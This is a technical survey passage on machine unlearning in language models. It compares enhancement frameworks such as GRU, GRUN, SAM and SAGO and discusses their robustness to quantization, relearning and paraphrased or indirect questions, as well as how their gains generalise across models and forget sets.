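| NPO with retain loss | 46.3 / 76.5 | 21.4 / 70.5 | 40.5 / 70.3 | 20.2 / 61.1 |

LAU strengthened forgetting in every case but usually also reduced related knowledge. Yuan and colleagues state in their abstract that this loss stays below 11.6%, yet it reaches 16% for NPO on Llama-3 and 41% for GA on Llama-3.1. They didn't compare the models at equal utility, so a stronger setting of the base method might have produced part of the effect. Under adversarial prompts, NPO models trained with LAU regained roughly half as much of the forgotten knowledge as those trained without it.

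Yuan and colleagues tested prompts but not relearning, and later evidence suggests that the protection extends only weakly to relearning. The Llama-3 comparison above by Wang, Zhang and colleagues included latent adversarial training, a closely related method by Sheshadri and colleagues. After fine-tuning on the six tasks, its average WMDP score was 36%, only three points better than plain NPO. A model can learn to withstand changes to its internal vectors while its weights remain easy to change back. SAM, which perturbs the weights, helped against both relearning and adversarial prompts.

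### Why storage at lower precision can restore content

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small number of values. With $N$ bits, the usual rule for a block of weights is

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

If the largest weight in the block is 0.08, the step $\Delta$ is 0.01 at 4 bits and 0.000625 at 8 bits. Suppose that unlearning moves a weight from 0.0320 to 0.0335. At 4 bits, both values round to 0.03, so the change disappears. At 8 bits, they round to 0.0319 and 0.0338, so the change survives.

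Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that quantizing an unlearned model can restore much of the knowledge it was meant to forget. Across methods with a retain loss, models kept on average 21% of that knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. The table gives some of their results on MUSE's news data. Each cell shows verbatim recall of the forget set, knowledge of the forget set and knowledge of the retain set.

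| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 / 63.9 / 55.2 | 40.8 / 66.4 / 54.1 | 34.2 / 54.4 / 48.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 / 33.1 / 55.0 | – | 18.5 / 36.0 / 46.5 |
| GradDiff | 0.0 / 28.9 / 34.2 | 0.0 / 26.9 / 33.6 | 25.0 / 50.1 / 47.7 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.3 / 46.1 / 38.6 | 0.1 / 44.2 / 37.0 | 33.2 / 51.4 / 48.2 |

At 4 bits, the NPO model scores almost the same as the 4-bit original. The GradDiff model comes close to the 4-bit original on both knowledge scores but reproduces less of the forget set verbatim. Both unlearned models do better on retained knowledge than they do at full precision. GPTQ and AWQ, which are more advanced quantization methods, give similar results. Only GA without a retain loss shows no recovery, because it had destroyed the model.

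Rounding may not be the whole explanation, because a weight near the boundary between two rounded values can move by a full step after a tiny change. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, point to sharpness instead. They find that unlearned models sit in a narrow dip of the forget loss, so the random shifts from rounding are enough to push them out. They also report a rise from 13% to 54% on the news data, which is smaller than the rise from 21% to 83%. Part of the difference arises because they compare the 4-bit models with the full-precision original, which recites more of the text than its own 4-bit version.

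### Remedies for quantization

Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose SURE, a method that makes larger changes to fewer weights. It raises the learning rate from about 0.00001 to between 0.00005 and 0.0002. To limit the damage, it updates only the modules with the largest forget gradients, at most the top 10%. On the Harry Potter books, with the model quantized to 4 bits, adding SURE to NPO with a retain loss cut verbatim recall from 66.0 to 0 and retained knowledge from 53.2 to 43.2. Adding it to GradDiff also cut recall to 0, but the model's score on a test of factual questions fell from 6.7 to 0 even before quantization. They acknowledge that SURE is very sensitive to its settings.

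*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) freezes the original model and trains only LoRA adapters. On the books data, this raised utility after 4-bit quantization from 50.2 to 58.1 for NPO with a retain loss. GRUN's small modules also kept their effect after quantization.

Wang, Deng and colleagues flatten the forget loss with the very noise that quantization will cause. They first find the weights for which the forget loss is sharply curved and the retain loss is flat. During training, they compute the forget gradient with those weights already rounded. They also update only the layers with the largest forget gradients relative to their retain gradients. These are the 4-bit results on the news data, in the same format as above:

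| Remedy | GradDiff | NPO with retain loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 / 50.1 / 47.7 | 33.2 / 51.4 / 48.2 |
| SURE | 21.2 / 34.6 / 32.0 | 21.1 / 35.9 / 32.0 |
| Rounding during training | 21.1 / 28.3 / 32.8 | 21.8 / 34.3 / 37.2 |

Both remedies bring the forgetting scores close to the 4-bit retrained model's 18.5 and 36.0. But that model scores 46.5 on retained knowledge, about 9 points more than the best result here. Rounding during training beats SURE on retained knowledge by 5 points with NPO and by less than 1 point with GradDiff.

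*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) found the same conflict across seven methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The forgetting survived 8-bit quantization, but at 4 bits no method combined strong forgetting, high utility and resistance to quantization. Once a model became resistant, its accuracy on retained data collapsed, whatever the other settings. The tests quantized LoRA adapters, so putting the update in an adapter doesn't protect it if the adapter is quantized too.

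*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for its new unlearning method, MASC. After 4-bit quantization, MASC's verbatim score on the news data rose by only 4.7 points, to 5.8, and its score on questions about the forgotten articles rose by 9.4 points, to 28.8. Both remain below the 4-bit retrained model's scores. These results cover only forgetting, so they don't show whether MASC also keeps its utility after quantization.

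## Whether the gains carry over to other forget sets and models

Most of the evidence for a framework comes from the people who proposed it, on models and forget sets that they chose. A claim that a framework is general can mean five things:

- It helps whichever base loss does the forgetting.
- It helps with different forget sets, such as invented authors, hazardous knowledge and news articles, and with small and large ones.
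- It helps on models of other families and sizes.
- The gain remains when someone scores the same model with other metrics.
- A group with no stake in the framework gets the same result.

### Coverage of the published tests

| Framework | Base losses | Forget sets | Main models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Seven on TOFU, and RMU on WMDP | TOFU, WMDP, MUSE | Phi-1.5, Llama-2-7B, Zephyr-7B |
| GRUN | GradDiff, NPO, IDK, RMU | TOFU, WMDP | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B |
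| WAGLE | GradDiff, NPO, IDK | TOFU, WMDP, Harry Potter books, toxic replies | Llama-2-7B-chat, Zephyr-7B |
| SOUL | Several, including GradDiff | TOFU | Several, including Llama-2-7B |
| Sharpness-aware unlearning (SAM) | GradDiff, NPO, RMU, EFUF | WMDP, MUSE, invented objects in captions | Zephyr-7B, LLaVA-1.5-7B, mPLUG-Owl-7B |
| ILU | NPO, RMU | WMDP, MUSE | Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| SAGO | GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO | WMDP, RWKU | Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct |

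The entry for SOUL relies on the survey by Ren and colleagues and on a comparison by Gao and colleagues. None of the models named here has more than 8 billion parameters, and the newest, Llama 3.1 8B, is from 2024. Zephyr-7B appears in five of the seven rows and is a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, so the models are less varied than their names suggest.

The base losses GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO are also similar. All three are ascent-based, so a component that limits the damage from one will probably do the same for the others. IDK and RMU are a harder test, and the results with them are mixed. GRUN helped IDK a great deal. SAM did little for RMU, but ILU helped it much more.

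### A large gain may only reflect a bad baseline

In the WMDP tests by Xiao and colleagues, SAGO raised NPO's MMLU score by 17.8 points on biology, a smaller gain than the other two base methods got, and by 11.7 points on cybersecurity, a larger gain than theirs. Within each topic, the three methods' final scores differed by less than four points. The size of the gain mostly reflects how far the base method's score had fallen, so the gain on one forget set is a poor predictor of the gain on another.

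A user could also switch to a better base method instead of adding a framework. Xiao and colleagues ran RMU alone on the same model. SAGO had a clear advantage over it on biology, where SimNPO with SAGO scored 7.3 points higher on MMLU at almost the same WMDP score. The advantage was small on cybersecurity, where GradDiff with SAGO scored 1.9 points higher on MMLU, with slightly more forgetting.

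The gains also depend on the form of the question. RWKU tests related knowledge with fill-in-the-blank sentences and direct questions. When Xiao and colleagues added PCGrad to GradDiff, the score rose from 13.5 to 23.8 on direct questions but fell from 17.4 to 13.7 on blanks. The combined score rose by 3.3 points, so it doesn't show the loss on blanks. With NPO, SAGO beat PCGrad by 20.4 points on direct questions and 6.2 on blanks.

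### A re-test of GRUN

Turani and colleagues compared GRUN with their own method, GUARD-IT, which also pairs a gate with an edit of the model's internal representations but trains neither. GUARD-IT sorts the forget set into topics and stores the model's average internal state for each. A small separate encoder compares every prompt with these topics. If a prompt is similar enough, GUARD-IT rotates the model's internal state at one layer away from the stored average, without changing the state's length. GUARD-IT has no base loss to swap, so it is an alternative to enhancement frameworks rather than one of them.

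The re-test covers three Llama models and two TOFU splits and averages results over five random seeds. Arrows in the table go from the base method alone to the base method with GRUN. A higher memorization score (Mem) means more forgetting, and a higher gibberish score means cleaner text. Models trained only on the retain set scored 0.61 to 0.65 on Mem and 0.90 to 0.92 on gibberish.

| Base method | Model and split | Mem | Utility | Gibberish score | Forget quality with GRUN |
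|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 1B, 1% | 0.45 → 0.99 | 0.59 → 0.27 | 0.87 → 0.24 | $1.9 \times 10^{-23}$ |
| GA | 3B, 1% | 0.41 → 0.99 | 0.67 → 0.62 | 0.87 → 0.04 | $1.9 \times 10^{-23}$ |
| GA | 8B, 1% | 0.37 → 0.99 | 0.64 → 0.62 | 0.86 → 0.06 | $1.9 \times 10^{-23}$ |
| GA | 1B, 5% | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.17 → 0.12 | $1.9 \times 10^{-119}$ |
| GA | 3B, 5% | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.00 → 0.42 | 0.08 → 0.27 | $1.9 \times 10^{-119}$ |
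| GA | 8B, 5% | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.00 → 0.55 | 0.04 → 0.17 | $1.9 \times 10^{-119}$ |
| NPO | 1B, 1% | 0.43 → 0.61 | 0.59 → 0.60 | 0.91 → 0.41 | 0.58 |
| NPO | 3B, 1% | 0.41 → 0.64 | 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.89 → 0.07 | 0.58 |
| NPO | 8B, 1% | 0.36 → 0.07 | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.014 |
| NPO | 1B, 5% | 0.52 → 0.67 | 0.45 → 0.57 | 0.91 → 0.11 | $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| NPO | 3B, 5% | 0.52 → 0.71 | 0.50 → 0.66 | 0.94 → 0.05 | $9.7 \times 10^{-4}$ |
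| NPO | 8B, 5% | 0.54 → 0.09 | 0.61 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.83 | $1.4 \times 10^{-11}$ |

The re-test supports the claim that GRUN preserves utility. Using GRUN with NPO kept utility within 0.03 of the original model's in all six cases, and on the 5% split utility was higher than with plain NPO at every model size. On the same split, plain GA reduced the utility of the two larger models to zero, while GRUN with GA preserved much of it.

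The forgetting is much less convincing, because none of the 12 cases combined real forgetting with clean text. Replies to forget-set questions were mostly gibberish with GA, and with NPO on the two smaller models. With NPO on the 8B model, the text stayed fluent, but the model forgot hardly anything, far less than with plain NPO. GUARD-IT combined real forgetting with clean text in all six settings, with a Mem of 0.53 to 0.68 and a gibberish score of 0.80 to 0.84.

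The usual scores can be misleading, as they were for NPO with GRUN on the 3B model and the 1% split. Mem was 0.64, almost the same as the retain-only model's 0.62. Utility equalled the original model's, and forget quality was far above the usual threshold of 0.05. The unlearning would look nearly perfect from these three scores alone, but the gibberish score was only 0.07.

The forget qualities for GA are the lowest that the exact version of the test can produce. With 40 questions, the minimum is 2 divided by the number of ways to split 80 values into two groups of 40:

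$$\frac{2}{\binom{80}{40}} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{-23}$$

The test gives this value only if the truth ratios of the two models don't overlap at all. By this test, then, GRUN with GA left the model as different as possible from one that never saw the data.

### How much weight the re-test deserves

The two papers share one test case, NPO with GRUN on Llama 3.1 8B and the 5% split. Ren and colleagues reported a ROUGE-L recall of 0.020 on the forget set, so the model's answers contained almost none of the wording of the correct ones. But Turani and colleagues got a Mem of 0.09, which suggests that the model still retained nearly all the information it was meant to forget.

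Different metrics could explain part of this, because ROUGE depends on the written answer and Mem on probabilities. GRUN edits only the last token of the prompt, so it may divert the start of an answer but leave the model able to continue correctly when given the true opening words. Mem is also a harmonic mean, so one very low score among its four parts would be enough to produce 0.09. Forget quality was also very low here, but it too depends on probabilities. Turani and colleagues don't report ROUGE for GRUN, so the two results might both be correct, in which case GRUN would change the model's answers without removing much of the underlying knowledge.

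Tuning may explain more, because Turani and colleagues ran GRUN with the configuration that Ren and colleagues had released and describe no search for better settings. They also list no learning rate, training length or stopping rule for it. By contrast, they chose the better of two training lengths for the ordinary base methods and tried ten strengths at several layers for GUARD-IT. The GradDiff version of GRUN originally stopped training when the forget loss passed a threshold, and a threshold that suits one model may let another keep training until it writes nonsense.

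The position of GRUN's modules may also be a problem on small models. Modules placed at the same distances from the end of the network would be at layers 32, 26 and 21 of 32 in the 8B model, but at layers 16, 10 and 5 of 16 in the 1B model. The earliest gate in the 1B model would then have to distinguish prompts less than a third of the way through the network, where the representations carry less of the text's meaning. This can't explain the 8B model's results, since that model has the same layers in both papers.

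The testers also had an interest in GRUN doing badly, since it is the closest rival to their method. But the finding that GRUN wrote gibberish doesn't depend on how good GUARD-IT is, and anyone can check it by reading the answers. The re-test is good evidence that GRUN's released settings don't transfer to smaller Llama models. It is weaker evidence that GRUN can't work on them, because nobody tuned it for those models. It also raises real doubt about how much GRUN makes the 8B model forget. To settle that, someone would need to score the same GRUN model with both ROUGE and Mem and publish a sample of its answers.

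### Other tests by outside groups

Gao and colleagues ranked GradDiff with SOUL's optimizer against their own adapter on TOFU, but isolating what SOUL adds requires comparing GradDiff under SOUL's optimizer with GradDiff under an ordinary one.

The closest outside evidence for GRU is the PCGrad experiment by Xiao and colleagues. Their whole-network version uses the same projection as GRU. With GradDiff, it kept MMLU at 51.0% after unlearning biology on Zephyr-7B. GRU reached only 30.0% with GradDiff on the same model, probably because GRU doesn't add the full retain gradient after the correction. The experiment therefore supports the projection only when it is combined with a strong retain step.

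*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) discusses GRU as related work, but its main comparisons on TOFU and WMDP include only its own proposals and base methods. The sharpness-aware approach has the broadest outside support, because Fang and colleagues found that a version of it also worked on models that describe images.

### When two groups run the same base method

The paper by Li and colleagues is still useful for checking the baselines, because its experiments used the same three Llama models, library, learning rate and batch size as those of Turani and colleagues. The table gives Mem on TOFU's 5% split for the 1B, 3B and 8B models, in that order.

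| Method | Turani and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Retain-only model | 0.65 / 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.58 / 0.55 / 0.57 |
| GradDiff | 0.91 / 0.92 / 0.99 | 0.48 / 0.42 / 0.40 |
| NPO | 0.52 / 0.52 / 0.54 | 0.53 / 0.55 / 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.29 / 0.17 / 0.15 | 0.49 / 0.38 / 0.45 |

The two groups' results agree closely for NPO but not at all for GradDiff. In one paper GradDiff forgets far too much and badly damages the model, and in the other it forgets somewhat too little. Turani and colleagues fixed GradDiff's retain loss weight at 1, while Li and colleagues tried seven values from 0.5 to 10. For RMU, Turani and colleagues used one layer and one strength. Li and colleagues tried three layers and seven strengths, and their models forgot considerably more.

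A framework added to the first version of GradDiff could therefore show a large gain that would mostly disappear with the second version. Even the retain-only models' scores differ by 0.07 to 0.10, so the two papers' absolute scores aren't comparable, although both papers used the same library.

Differences in tuning can also look like effects of model size. On the 1% split, Turani and colleagues report that NPO with a KL retain loss had a Mem of 0.43 on the 1B model, 0.15 on the 3B model and 0.35 on the 8B model. The 3B model may have forgotten less because they trained it for 5 epochs and the others for 10. With 40 questions in batches of 32, 5 epochs amount to at most 10 updates. UNDIAL, a base method that trains the model on adjusted versions of its own predictions, has the same pattern, with scores of 0.48, 0.08 and 0.49. The paper concludes that UNDIAL's forgetting depends on the split,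 because it worked with the 3B model on the 5% split. But that run lasted 10 epochs, so training length is a simpler explanation.

### Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5

The newest models in these comparisons are Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, both from 2026. TOFU had no fine-tuned versions of either, so Turani and colleagues trained and released their own. They tested only base methods and GUARD-IT on these models, not GRUN or any other enhancement framework. Each cell shows Mem, utility and the gibberish score on the 5% split. RMU here includes a KL retain loss.

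| Model | Original utility | GradDiff | SimNPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.60 | 0.91 / 0.05 / 0.28 | 0.67 / 0.38 / 0.82 | 0.12 / 0.59 / 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.99 / 0.62 / 0.05 | 0.74 / 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.03 / 0.64 / 0.86 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.67 | 0.46 / 0.57 / 0.83 | 0.56 / 0.44 / 0.77 | 0.12 / 0.67 / 0.86 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.75 | 0.31 / 0.68 / 0.74 | 0.55 / 0.52 / 0.39 | 0.00 / 0.75 / 0.85 |
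| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 0.34 | 0.65 / 0.13 / 0.25 | 0.52 / 0.26 / 0.78 | 0.00 / 0.32 / 0.85 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.48 | 0.99 / 0.01 / 0.29 | 0.27 / 0.41 / 0.69 | 0.00 / 0.47 / 0.85 |

GradDiff damages both Llama models and both Qwen models in some way, but on Gemma it forgets moderately and keeps most of the utility. Similarly, GA on the 1% split leaves Gemma 4 E4B with a utility of 0.73 and Qwen 3.5 0.8B with 0.00. The problem a framework is meant to correct may therefore be severe in one model family and mild in another.

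GUARD-IT didn't transfer unchanged either. It needed a strength of 0.2 to 0.3 on Llama, 0.5 on Gemma and 1.0 on Qwen, and even then its Mem on Qwen was only 0.35 to 0.43, well below the retain-only models' 0.51 to 0.56. Turani and colleagues suspect that the families differ in the scale of their internal activations. Such a difference would also affect several constants in the frameworks, including GRU's clipping threshold, which depends on the usual length of a gradient, and SAM's radius, which depends on how sharply the loss curves. Both would probably need retuning for a new family, so any claim that a framework works on any model should include how much tuning it requires.

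### How the forget set changes the result

The simplest difference between forget sets is the number of examples. GA does Llama no harm on the 1% split but destroys the model on the 5% split. The order of the requests also matters. Turani and colleagues divided the 5% split into ten parts of 20 questions and had each base method unlearn them in sequence. After the sixth part, GA on the 1B model still averaged 0.44 across Mem and utility and wrote clean text. After the eighth, the average was 0.00. By the tenth, eight of the 16 combinations of method and model size had reached zero. RMU with a KL retain loss improved from 0.40 to 0.48 between the sixth part and the tenth.

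The subject of the forget set can change the ranking of methods. On MUSE's news articles, Reisizadeh and colleagues measured a utility of 46.7 for BLUR, their method that prioritizes forgetting over retention, and 37.5 for the next best method, NPO. On the Harry Potter books, BLUR scored 52.7 and SimNPO came second with 49.3, so BLUR's lead was 3.4 points instead of 9.2. The retrained model scored far higher on the books, at 74.5, and all the methods in that comparison reproduced less of the text than it did.

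In practice, the exact text that the model learned from may be unavailable. Turani and colleagues tested this case on GUARD-IT, which is not a fine-tuning framework, by building its topic averages from a paraphrased version of the forget set. This weakened forgetting, while paraphrasing the users' questions had no measurable effect. A test with reworded questions therefore doesn't show how well a method works with reworded training data.

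### Answers that mean the same thing

A model can also retain a supposedly forgotten fact and state it in different words. Li and colleagues report an example from TOFU, in which a question asks what language the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in. After NPO, a model still answered correctly that she mainly writes in English. Because the wording had changed, ROUGE-L fell from 1.00 to 0.20 and the probability of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and both drops suggest successful forgetting.

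They trace this to the fact that a model's next-token probabilities must add up to 1. When GA pushes one token down, the others have to rise. Let $z_v$ be the model's raw score for token $v$, $p_v$ its probability and $y$ the token from the forget set. If we treat the scores as the quantities being trained, one GA step with learning rate $\eta$ changes them by

$$\Delta z_v = \eta\,(p_v - 1) \text{ for } v = y, \qquad \Delta z_v = \eta\,p_v \text{ for all other tokens}$$

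The most likely alternatives therefore gain the most probability, and these are often synonyms. Li and colleagues call this the squeezing effect. To test it, they sampled answers from the original model, sorted them by probability and used another language model to rate how close each was in meaning to the forgotten answer. The most likely answers were the closest, and they rose in probability during NPO training. The NPO model's final answers were also much closer to the forgotten ones than a retrained model's were.

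Their remedy has two parts. The first, BS-T, lowers the likeliest alternatives along with the original token. In place of the single token $y$, it uses the target

$$t = (1 - \lambda)\,e_y + \lambda\,q$$

where $e_y$ puts all the weight on $y$, and $q$ is the model's own prediction, restricted to its $k$ likeliest tokens and rescaled to add up to 1. Here $\lambda$ sets how much of the pressure goes to those tokens. The scores then change by $\eta(p - t)$. Suppose the forget-set answer continues with "typically", and the model might also say "mainly" or "usually". With $k = 3$ and $\lambda = 0.5$:

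| Next word | Probability | Target $t$ | Change under GA, in units of $\eta$ | Change under BS-T, in units of $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| typically | 0.6 | 0.83 | −0.40 | −0.23 |
| mainly | 0.2 | 0.11 | +0.20 | +0.09 |
| usually | 0.1 | 0.06 | +0.10 | +0.04 |
| All others | 0.1 | 0 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

In this example the synonyms still rise, but by less than half as much. The second part, BS-S, has the model write several confident answers to each forget-set question and adds them to the forget set. BS-S counts as an enhancement framework because any base loss can process the added answers.

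On TOFU, BS-S had the best average of forgetting and utility in all nine combinations of model and split, beating the best base method by 0.01 to 0.06. On WMDP it did about as well as RMU, forgetting slightly more biology (26% accuracy against 29%) but scoring slightly lower on MMLU (54% against 55%). BS-S used BS-T's loss in these comparisons, so they don't show what it would add to NPO or GradDiff. The squeezing effect is still a concern for every framework that makes GA or NPO gentler, since a correction that preserves fluency may also preserve fluent paraphrases of the forgotten fact.

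### Indirect questions and conversations

TOFU, WMDP and MUSE score each prompt on its own, and TOFU's questions usually name the author. A user could instead ask what the father of the author of "Promise by the Seine" did for a living, and the model would have to identify the author before it could recall the father's job. In a conversation, the user might name the author only in the first message and ask about "his mother" in the last.

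Gates are the most likely to fail here. When Turani and colleagues replaced GUARD-IT's encoder with a program that only matches words, the results on TOFU were equally good. The gate evidently needs little more than a familiar name or topic, and an indirect question may contain neither. Even with direct questions, the gate opened on only 86% of the forget set, and this fell to 74% when they wrapped the same questions in instructions designed to get around safeguards.

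GRUN's gate uses the model's representation of the whole prompt, which might help with indirect questions, but its tests with paraphrases don't settle whether it does. Gradient correction and weight masks have no gate that could miss an indirect question, but their result also depends on whether they change the computation that produces the answer. These frameworks' published gains are evidence about direct questions, so a developer who expects conversations would need to test those separately.

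### Combining frameworks

The experiments in the coverage table add one framework at a time to a base loss. Some methods do combine components of different kinds. Hu and colleagues join weight selection to gradient projection, and Li and colleagues use BS-T inside BS-S. But those are parts of one design, and their results don't show whether two separately developed frameworks would add up. The mechanics rule out some pairs:

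- GRU adds nothing after SAGO. No weight in a SAGO update moves against the retain gradient, so GRU has no conflict to correct. The only exception arises if GRU's moving average differs from the current retain gradient.
- A weight mask has nothing to act on in GRUN, which already freezes the original weights. SAM could make GRUN's small modules more stable, though not harder to delete.
- SAM and GRU could work together, since GRU can correct the forget gradient that SAM computes at the shifted weights. Each step would then need two forget gradients and one retain gradient.

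The result of combining a mask with GRU depends on which is applied first. If $g_f = (-2, 1)$ and $g_r = (1, 1)$, GRU's corrected gradient is (−1.5, 1.5). Freezing the second weight afterwards leaves (−1.5, 0), whose inner product with $g_r$ is −1.5, so the update conflicts with $g_r$ again. If the mask comes first, only the first weight can change. Its two gradients have opposite signs, so GRU reduces the update to zero. The effect would be less extreme in a real network, where many weights stay free. Even so, a mask that selects weights with conflicting gradients, as WAGLE's can, may leave GRU able to forget very little. A study of such a pair should therefore report results for the base method alone, with each framework, and with both.

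### A minimal test for a claim of generality

A new framework doesn't have to pass every possible test, but its developers could cover the five kinds of generality with a modest set of runs:

1. Use three base losses that work differently, such as GradDiff, IDK and RMU, each with a retain loss.
2. Use two forget sets, one from a recent fine-tuning run (TOFU) and one from pretraining (WMDP or RWKU). Repeat one of them with a paraphrased or incomplete forget set.
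3. Use two model families with a small and a larger model in each. At least one family should play no part in the framework's development.
4. Give the base method and the framework the same number of tuning trials, and publish the settings for every run, including the number of updates.
5. Compare the models at equal utility. Mixing in some of the original weights achieves this for most frameworks. GRUN changes no weights, so there one can multiply the edit by a number between 0 and 1 instead.
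6. Report extraction strength, utility and the gibberish score, along with one measure of meaning, such as a language model's judgement of whether the answer still reveals the fact. Include some indirect questions and some short conversations.
7. Run three random seeds, and publish every result separately, because an average can hide a model that collapsed.
8. Have another group run the released code on a model of its own choice, with permission to tune it.

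Three losses, two forget sets and four models give 24 combinations. Running each with and without the framework on three seeds makes 144 runs, half of them on TOFU. On the 5% split, Turani and colleagues measured a median training time for the base methods of 7 minutes on the 1B model and 85 minutes on the 8B model, which needed two GPUs. If the 72 TOFU runs are split evenly between these two model sizes and the framework adds no time, they would take about 55 hours before tuning. The tuning trials would take several times as long, but tuning is also the weakest part of the published comparisons.
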